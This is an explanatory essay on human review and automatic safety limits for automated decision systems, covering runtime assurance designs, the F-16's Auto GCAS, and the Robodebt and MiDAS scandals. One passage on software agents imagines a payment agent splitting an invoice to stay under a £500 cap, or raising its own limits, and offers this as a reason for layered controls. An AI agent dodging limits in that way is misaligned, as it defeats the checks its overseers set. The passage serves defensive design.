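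After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car in time. The driver bore some blame because, as the EDPS notes, she was watching a television show on her phone. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, and Uber controlled the software and the brakes.

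Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. She is writing about public blame, which can influence legal liability but differs from it.

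This weakens the argument that approval makes someone answerable. It is fair to hold an official responsible for a decision only if she had a reasonable chance of getting it right. In the office that allowed 84 seconds for each case, the official who signed Lena's refusal would be the obvious person to discipline, although someone else decided how much time she had.

### Approving the system first

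Green proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard instead. In the first of two stages, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to justify this use in writing. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was, and Green suggests police facial recognition as one. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and whether the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes.

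If a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, Green would also leave the decision to people unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that plans to have people oversee an algorithm must show that they can, and until it does, the working assumption is that oversight will probably fail. Green recommends starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, because they are quick, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. If both go well, the agency can introduce the system but must keep monitoring how staff respond to it.

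In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on the proposed use, and the City Council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a procedure like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them. This would be a weaker check because the agency makes the final decision.

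*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), written on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, also proposes first asking whether AI suits the task at all, in this case for public benefits. It would give formal powers to benefit recipients or a body they can join. These should include at least the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors, if not the power to approve or reject a system.

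They put more effort than Green into the review of individual decisions. Staff numbers would rise with the caseload, and staff would see the claimant's original data as well as the software's interpretation of it. The agency would record how often staff overruled the software and investigate if the rate suddenly dropped. If the software regularly underestimated the care that people with cerebral palsy needed, senior staff would correct the software, so caseworkers would not have to correct each decision.

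They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when a lack of reviewers causes delays. This would help new applicants like Lena and give the agency a financial reason to employ enough reviewers. *Rethinking the Loop* uses some of its evidence less carefully. At one point it cites Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, which is nearly the opposite of what Green found, though it discusses the weaknesses of reviewers elsewhere.

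### The reply

Supporters of approval can accept most of this evidence and conclude that agencies should fund review properly and test it. An official's performance in 84 seconds without access to the bank statement is weak evidence of what she could do in fifteen minutes with it. The Polish managers who forbade changes could have allowed them. The EDPS rejects its twelve assumptions but still recommends sufficient time, training on examples of system failure, a second reviewer for critical decisions and regular external audits. Green accepts that better design would probably improve oversight somewhat, for instance by asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

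Institutional approval also can't stop a particular wrong output. Even if a city council approves housing benefit software after a careful trial, the software will make some errors, and the council will not see them before they take effect. A reviewer who opens Lena's bank statement can correct the error in her case. Green does not propose to abolish such review, so an agency could have both institutional approval and review of individual cases.

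They still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green generally favors carrying on without the algorithm. This is sensible if the existing process works tolerably well, but less so if claimants wait months for a decision that software could help make in a day.

The reply is weakest on funding. Agencies often buy these systems because they are short of staff, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of proper oversight to offset some of the hoped-for savings. A legislature that requires review without funding it is likely to get 84-second reviews.

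### What would count as proof

Both sides could accept much the same experiment. Researchers would take cases with known answers, including some the software got wrong, and compare officials alone, the software alone and officials reviewing the software. If officials reviewing the software did no better than the software alone, review would not be improving accuracy. If they did no better than officials alone, the agency would need another reason to use the software, such as speed.

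If working officials clearly made better decisions when they reviewed automated ones, that would meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, but it would not answer objections to the system's purpose. If reviewers with enough time, information and authority caught almost no errors, that should persuade supporters of human approval to stop relying on it to prevent them. Supporters might still want an official to explain a refusal, but they would have to defend that for reasons other than preventing errors.

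Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to a system that is usually right, so one trial before launch is not enough. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) therefore proposes testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system.

The EDPS describes a way to measure how often reviewers catch errors, used in X-ray screening. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could plant false recommendations among real ones, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. If it planted 100 and reviewers caught 70, the true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 78%. Without planted errors, someone would have to recheck about 5,000 decisions to find 100 errors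 in software that is wrong 2% of the time.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Promptly telling reviewers which errors were planted should reduce that risk, since they would know the software had not made those errors.

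## The case for automatic limits between output and action

Planted errors can measure whether reviewers notice mistakes, but even a reviewer who notices every one needs time to act. Many engineers who work on aircraft, cars and robots agree with Bainbridge that a failure developing within seconds needs an automatic response. They would put a small automatic check between the complicated system and whatever carries out its decisions, and keep the check simple enough to prove mathematically that it works.

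Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, want a proof of safety because testing a driverless car is so slow. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers estimate that showing a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the driving software. Even then, a car with twice the permitted rate of fatal accidents would have about a 14% chance of completing the billion hours without one.

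A program that only compares a distance with a minimum is much easier to verify than a whole driving system. If the proof for that program holds no matter what the driving software does, the driving software can stay unverified.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published an influential design of this kind, called Simplex, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

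Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose there is a slow sorting program proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

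Sha means the last point seriously, because people are among the components that nobody can verify. For example, a patient recovering from surgery may have a button to request more morphine, and the pump has to be safe no matter how often the patient presses it.

Steering an aircraft is harder to check than sorting, since a monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. In Simplex, the monitor instead predicts the state that each command from the complex controller would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover the aircraft from that state, the monitor lets the command through. If recovery is in doubt, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. The handover has to happen while recovery is still possible, so the monitor can't wait until the aircraft becomes unstable.

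Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is active, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Engineers who use this design have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault on a list drawn up in advance. The guarantee does not cover faults missing from the list.

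### Working out the permitted actions in advance

Some controllers are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Nobody writes the rules these controllers follow, so nobody can check them line by line. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed adding a *shield* that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

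To build a shield, the designers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. They then supply a simplified model of how the environment responds to each action. An algorithm searches the model for actions that could leave the learner unable to avoid breaking the rule, and the shield forbids those actions.

Suppose a 10-litre water tank must never overflow. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, cannot close for three seconds. If it opens when the tank holds 7 litres, up to 6 more could come in before it can close, which is 3 too many. Checking only one second ahead would not reveal this, because the tank would hold at most 9 litres by then. The shield therefore lets the learner open the valve only when the tank holds 4 litres or less.

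The guarantee does not depend on how the learner works, which is a great advantage when the learner is a large neural network. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, the shielded learners always did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and usually learned better. The main drawback, they say, is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes most of that work for small simulated worlds. Its software generates the model from the simulation and computes the shield once, before training starts, so the user doesn't have to write or read the model. In one test world, the learner has to cross slippery ground beside lava. Slips are random, so the shield uses a threshold on the probability of ending up in the lava. In the other, an adversary tries to catch the learner, and the shield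 assumes that the adversary will make the most dangerous move available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is also about the weaker, probabilistic kind of guarantee used in the lava world.

A simulation is an unusually easy case because its code describes everything that can happen in it. A waterworks has no such code, so someone has to measure how fast the valve lets water in.

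### Slowing down near the edge

Shields suit a choice between separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve. For a machine that moves continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, the subject of the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). This is a formula that turns the state of the machine into a single number, *h*, which measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the set of safe states, zero at the edge and negative outside. In a common version, the machine must always satisfy the condition

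d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *k* is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. It follows that a machine with a margin of *h*₀ at the start still has at least *h*₀e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds. That number gets closer and closer to zero but never becomes negative, so the machine never leaves the safe set.

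For a robot driving towards a wall, the margin *h* is its distance from the wall. This margin shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition limits the speed to *k* × *h*. With *k* at 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away and 1 m/s at 2 metres. A filter can enforce this limit while interfering as little as possible. At 10 metres, it passes a command to drive at 3 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 8 m/s to 5 m/s. For a machine with many joints or wheels, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the permitted command closest to the controller's original command. One of the survey's applications is a robot that has to walk across stepping stones without missing any.

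### A minimum distance between cars

Unlike a wall, other drivers on the road may do something unexpected. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, accept that no car can be completely safe in these conditions. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars beside it steer into it, and the only way to rule this out is not to drive. They want a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

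The simplest of its rules is not to hit the car in front. The formula assumes a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind goes on accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes less hard than the one in front. The minimum safe distance between them is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*.

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *t* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time and *b* the least braking it can be relied on to manage. *w* is the speed of the car in front, and *B* is the hardest it is expected to brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop. The last term is the distance the car in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

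Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the car behind can cover 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. It then needs up to 21² / 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The car in front can stop in as little as 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

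A car can compare any plan with this minimum before carrying it out. As long as the gap stays large enough, the planning software can choose any action. If the gap becomes too small, the car has its half-second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still too small.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and it can't hit the car in front without first passing through an unsafe one. The required braking brings it to a safe gap or a stop without a collision, and the same reasoning then applies from there. When several cars are nearby, the software works out the acceleration allowed for each one and keeps to the lowest.

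*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about software-controlled machines, to repeat the proof for driving forwards and backwards along a lane. The paper then uses a proof-preserving method to convert the model into Python code that can be tested in a simulator.

### What the guarantees depend on

Each design guarantees something only if its assumptions about sensing, the model and the fallback are true.

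| Design | Guarantee | Sensing | Model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system stays where the simple controller can recover it | Readings show the true state | The monitor correctly predicts the effect of a command | The simple controller works and takes over in time |
| Shielding | The learner never breaks the rule, or does so only with a set probability | Readings show which state the system is in | The model includes everything the surroundings can do | At least one safe action always remains |
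| Control barrier function | The machine never leaves the safe set | Readings show the true margin | The equations of motion are right | Motors and brakes can carry out the command |
| RSS, following rule | The car never runs into the car in front | Distances and speeds are right | The car in front brakes no harder than expected | The car reacts in time and brakes as hard as promised |

The guarantee no longer holds if even one assumption is false. Suppose the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. It then stops in 20 metres, so the safe gap is 45.4 metres. A car that follows 40.4 metres behind and obeys every rule in the model still hits it, at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph). Similarly, if the tank's valve lets in 2.5 litres a second instead of 2, opening it when the tank holds 4 litres can raise the total to 11.5 litres, which is more than the tank's 10-litre capacity.

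The robot near the wall has a similar problem if its brakes are weak. If it can slow down by only 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s and has only 10. Designers can fix this by including the stopping distance in *h*, so that the filter starts braking earlier. *Control Barrier Functions* deals separately with machines that have limited motors and brakes, and with machines in which a command changes the acceleration first and the speed only later.

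Cruise's car in San Francisco made a wrong prediction and had a poor fallback. Braking is usually a good fallback for a car following another, but much less so for one halfway across a junction.

Designers can make the assumptions more cautious, but cars would then have to keep longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. If it assumed that the other car's brakes were infinitely strong, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example above, it would then need a gap of 65.4 metres, and traffic would no longer flow normally. The researchers want regulators to set the figures, since these determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another. I think this is right in principle, but it means that a public body has to decide how much risk to accept before the proof can begin.

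The proof still reduces the remaining work, because finding out how hard cars really brake is easier than testing everything driving software might do.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has had a limit of this kind for more than a decade, with the pilot as the unverified component. Pilots can pass out in a hard turn, or fail to notice the ground approaching when they are busy or disoriented. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

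The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override it. A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard once passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to pull the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help.

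Lockheed Martin credits the system, installed on more than 600 aircraft, with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts appear to be several years old. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes but doesn't explain the estimate, so the saves are better evidence. No human reviewer could have saved the student, who was alone on board and unconscious.

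Warnings alone have worked less well. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or switch off systems that give too many false alarms. Auto GCAS follows three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots will switch off a system that endangers or annoys them. Auto GCAS avoids false alarms mainly by waiting, and a fighter that can pull 5g can wait longer than an aircraft that has to climb gently.

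The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### When the pilot and the limit lose the same data

On 6 May 2023 an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into thick cloud. About 11 seconds later it lost part of its electrical power. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the navigation unit stopped supplying valid data, and the pilot's main horizon display kept moving but showed the wrong attitude, with no warning that it had failed. The standby display disagreed with it. The pilot could not tell which way was up, descended without meaning to and ejected 710 feet above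 the ground. He had minor injuries, and the $29.4 million aircraft was destroyed.

The aircraft had Auto GCAS, which is designed for situations like a disoriented pilot descending in cloud. But the system needs data on the aircraft's position and orientation, and the power failure had cut off that data, so it recorded a fault and did not operate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) lists Auto GCAS among several essential systems that failed in less than 30 seconds.

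Auto GCAS probably should have stayed off without valid data, since a 5g pull in the wrong direction could itself cause a crash. But the pilot lost the protection just when he needed it. Nine days earlier, the same aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS fault, and technicians had replaced the batteries in the navigation unit. The investigators found no evidence that this was relevant, and they could not establish why the power failed.

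If a reviewer and an automatic limit each miss one error in ten, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. That calculation no longer applies if both depend on the same sensor, because a single fault can make both fail. Similarly, if a benefits official and an automatic filter both rely on the savings figure that software extracted from an applicant's bank statement, both can miss an error in that figure.

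### Small aircraft, learned controllers and software agents

LeClair and colleagues propose a version for small civil aircraft that would send its commands through the existing autopilot. Because the autopilot turns and climbs only at normal rates, one faulty command could not throw the controls to their extremes. Their experimental system flew 53 times, for 61.3 hours in all. It avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened without need, but the flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. The researchers accept that such a system will occasionally create a danger where there was none, and propose that regulators weigh this against the crashes it prevents.

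The experimental system used run-time assurance, an approach in which a trusted component limits a complex one while it operates. The US Air Force is testing such limits on AI-flown aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62, an experimental jet, through 27 interceptions of another aircraft in April 2026. A second experiment used an outside developer's agent to evaluate updated safety constraints, which are meant to stop autonomous systems from exceeding the operator's limits. DefenseScoop gives no results for the constraints.

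Limits can also apply to software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in other programs. Suppose an organisation lets an agent pay invoices, and the payment system refuses any payment above £500. This check is easy to verify, and it holds however persuasive the agent's reasons are. But the agent could pay a £900 invoice in two parts, so the organisation also needs a limit on the daily total. It must also make sure the agent can't raise either limit or pay through another account.

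A rule of this kind is much harder to write against misleading emails, because no simple measurement separates them from honest ones. The agency could have another learned model judge the text, but that model would be about as hard to verify as the agent.

### Limits in a benefits office

A benefits agency can put similar limits on its payment system. The simplest is a cap on each payment. If the software misses a decimal point and turns a €415.00 housing payment into €41,500, a cap of €2,000 stops it. The cap does nothing if the software pays €415 to someone who should get €145. It can also stop a correct payment, such as two years of arrears owed to a claimant. The claimant then has to wait for an official, so the agency needs someone available to release the money.

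A second limit is that no benefit stops without notice. The payment system could block any attempt to stop a payment until a month after the agency has written to the claimant, and also while a reply from the claimant is unanswered. HMRC has followed the one-month rule as a policy since March 2026. If the payment system enforced the limit, it would hold even when staff forgot it.

This guarantee also depends on assumptions. If the agency has an old address, the system will record that it sent the letter and stop the payment a month later, even though the family never knew about it. If staff can reduce a payment to zero without formally stopping it, they can bypass the rule by accident. Someone also has to keep the software consistent with the law, and nobody did that with the software used for Australia's job seekers.

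An agency can also limit how many people a faulty system can affect. If HMRC's overall figure of 59% eligible holds for its busiest known week in October 2025, about 3,090 eligible families lost their payments that week. Under the later cap of 50 new cases a week, the same error rate would have affected about 30. The cap works even if the agency doesn't know which matches are wrong, and it gives the agency time to discover the problem while few families are affected.

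None of these limits would help Lena. Her wrongful refusal is below any cap, stops no existing payment and affects one person. The agency could add a rule that compares recorded savings with rent arrears, but only if someone had thought to compare them beforehand. Otherwise it could block every refusal until an official has looked at the case, but the automatic limit would then be a requirement for human approval.

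## The case for acting first and correcting errors afterwards

Holding every refusal until an official has reviewed it would help Lena but make everyone else wait. Some people think this wait usually does more harm than the errors that review would prevent. They would let software decide routine cases at once and have officials review the ones people object to.

### What review costs the people who wait

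Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims a year with software that is wrong 2% of the time. If reviewing every claim adds a month to each, claimants wait an extra 100,000 months in total. Without review, 2,000 people receive a wrong decision, and if the agency takes three months to correct each one, they wait a total of 6,000 months. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would still miss 600 of them.

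This comparison treats every month of waiting as equally bad, but the 6,000 months fall on only 2,000 people, some of whom may lose their homes. It also assumes that the agency eventually corrects all 2,000 errors, which is the hardest part to achieve.

Acting first also frees staff. Suppose reviewing all 100,000 claims would take officials 25,000 hours. If software settled the 90,000 routine claims by itself, officials could spend two and a half hours on each of the other 10,000. In *Germany*, a survey of German law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) describe this as one of the attractions, because officials can concentrate on unusual cases and those that need judgement or empathy.

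Another argument for acting first is equal treatment. Two families with the same income and rent should get the same housing benefit, whichever official handles their file. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter mostly about automation's failures, accepts that software can be faster, cheaper and more consistent than officials. It cites research suggesting that judges grant bail less often just before lunch. Hunger may not be the reason, since critics of a well-known Israeli study of parole hearings attribute a similar pattern partly to the order of the cases, but few people doubt that officials decide similar cases differently.

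Consistency can also make mistakes easier to correct. If software misapplied a rule throughout March, the agency can search for every affected case and correct them together, whereas an official's mistakes are scattered across the files. This argument applies better to fixed rules than to language models, which may treat two similar applications differently.

Automation can even help eligible people who never apply, whom a careful review of applications would miss. In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament approved a law allowing "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority uses data it already holds to pay a benefit without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) gives family allowance as one of the models.

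### Germany: decisions with one lawful answer

Germany has allowed some decisions without human involvement since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

An authority has *discretion* when the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to waive a fee. It has a *margin of judgement* when it must apply a standard and the courts largely defer to its assessment, as they may with an examiner's view of a candidate's answer. Where it has neither, the law allows only one answer, so the software makes no choice that the legislature meant an official to make, and a court can check the result in full.

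Because automation requires a separate legal provision, the legislature rather than the agency chooses which procedures to automate. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets Germany's regional broadcasters fully automate decisions on the household broadcasting fee, again only where there is no discretion or margin of judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only one other practical example under section 35a, vehicle registration, so experience with it is limited.

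A decision can be hard even when the law allows only one answer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a law that depends on the "prevailing public interest". A court may insist on a single correct result, but software would have to weigh interests to reach it. Software can also get the facts wrong when the rule is simple. The €10,000 limit on Lena's savings leaves no room for discretion, but the software still refused her because it misread a number.

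Another 2017 amendment addresses part of this problem by requiring an authority that automates its decisions to consider significant facts the person supplies that the automatic procedure would miss. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, has published the same duty alongside a state version of section 35a. If Lena explained in her application that an old bank error made her statement look odd, the agency would have to consider this even if its software had no field for it.

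Under the tax code, tax offices can assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A risk management system flags unusual returns using confidential criteria, and staff check others at random. Taxpayers can also ask for an official to handle their return by filling in a special section of it. The general procedure act and the social welfare code have no comparable rule on how to make such a request.

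If an authority automates a decision without the necessary permission, the decision is unlawful. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, however, most scholars think it is not automatically void, so it generally stands until somebody challenges it. A court may even treat the breach as a procedural error and disregard it. But if the software exercised discretion, the decision is flawed in substance and may be void.

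Bavaria has now dropped the restriction on discretion. The weekly newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state parliament has passed a law allowing AI to make discretionary decisions in all kinds of administrative procedure. The government mentioned grants, market permits and simple building permits as sensible places to start. The debate, which Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* covered on 2 December 2026, was heated. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, argued that officials also make decisions that fail in court. Horst Arnold of the opposition Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the work to judges. People can still go to court under the new law, but they have to know they have grounds to.

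### Britain: permission with safeguards

Britain used to generally prohibit solely automated decisions, much as the EU's Article 22 does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows organisations to make them if they provide safeguards. The Act replaced the old rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). These articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

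Under Article 22A, the rules still cover only decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. Article 22B keeps restrictions much like the EU's for decisions that use sensitive data, which would usually include decisions about disability benefits.

The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to add to these requirements, including by setting rules on how and when an organisation must meet them. Ministers can also specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

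A briefing published by the UK Parliament while the bill was in committee objected to that last power. It also objected that people would lose their right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. Someone in Lena's position could previously object that the agency had no right to leave the decision to software. If no health data is involved, she may now have to accept the use of software and argue about the result instead.

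Article 22C sets no deadline for a human to intervene and does not stop the decision from taking effect in the meantime. It applies only to solely automated decisions. HMRC maintained that staff had made its Child Benefit suspensions, so it would presumably say that it owed those families none of the article's safeguards. Since 19 June 2026 Britain has had a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, described in Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. But a complaint about a claimant's data is separate from an appeal about her benefit, and she may need to pursue both.

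### What later correction has to achieve

Correcting errors afterwards can replace review before action only if the person affected learns of the decision and can contest it in time, and the agency then corrects the error and makes up for the loss. Some harm remains if any of these steps fails.

Learning of the decision includes learning why the agency made it. If a letter tells Lena only that she does not meet the financial conditions, she may assume that she misunderstood the limit. Levitina adds that if the agency also conceals that software was involved, regulators may never detect a breach either.

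The timing condition resembles the one for a reviewer, but the person affected now does most of the noticing:

time to learn + time to contest + time to correct < time to harm.

Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses Lena a benefit, and her landlord will evict her in six weeks. The refusal takes a week to reach her, she needs two weeks to gather her documents, and the agency takes six weeks to answer. The correction therefore comes three weeks after the eviction. The agency can still pay the missing benefit in full, but the payment will not get her home back.

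Compensating people for the loss means more than paying arrears. It may also mean covering interest, bank charges and borrowing costs, and repairing a damaged credit record. Some losses cannot be remedied, and the case for acting first is weakest where such losses are likely.

### Robodebt: the wrong formula

Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015. Benefits for people of working age depended on how much they earned each fortnight. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference with payslips or bank records, sometimes for work done years earlier, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year. It then calculated what the person should have received on that income and treated anything paid above that amount as a debt.

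Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and has no income for the other thirteen fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
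| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim | A$50 |

On an income of A$1,000, the benefit falls by A$450 (half of A$900) to A$50. Mia reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of thirteen fortnights, or A$5,850 altogether. In many cases the agency added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to A$6,435.

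Averaging does not always produce a false debt. If Mia had claimed all year and earned between A$100 and A$1,100 in every fortnight, her benefit would have fallen by 50 cents for each extra dollar she earned, and the annual total would have been right even if her pay varied. The method fails for people who move in and out of work, as many people who claim unemployment benefits do.

*Technology and Public Law* reports that errors in the method led to incorrect or inflated debts for more than 600,000 people. Some who called the agency spent eight hours on hold. People could contest a debt in principle, but the agency made them disprove it and had too few staff to answer their questions.

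Reviewing Mia's case before acting would have helped only if the reviewer had looked for her real fortnightly income. Before Robodebt, staff often responded to a mismatch by asking employers for payroll records. By late 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 cases a week. If each had needed an hour of staff time (an assumed figure), the agency would have needed more than 570 full-time reviewers. Much of the expected saving came from not doing that work.

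An official who checked only that the software had correctly divided a year's income by 26 would have approved Mia's debt. The rule itself was flawed because an annual average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019, in a case the government no longer contested, the Federal Court declared that the basis for such a debt was irrational and therefore unlawful.

The government announced refunds of about A$720 million in 2020. It then settled a class action for A$112 million, or about A$187 each if split equally among 600,000 people. A royal commission later condemned the scheme's "venality, incompetence and cowardice", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These remedies were substantial, but the 2025 agreement came ten years after the scheme began, and no payment could help those who had killed themselves.

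### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan spent about $46 million on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, and laid off staff at its unemployment agency. The system searched for discrepancies in claims, including differences between what workers and employers reported. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default.

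The penalty was 400% of the amount supposedly owed. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would have to repay it plus an $8,000 penalty, or $10,000 in total before interest. The state seized tax refunds and part of people's wages. According to *Technology and Public Law*, MiDAS falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy after wrongful accusations.

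The chapter gives the system's error rate as 93%, a figure from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 automatic findings. A fuller review of about 40,000 automatic findings later put the rate at 85%. The agency also examined about 22,600 findings in which staff had some part, and 44% of those were wrong.

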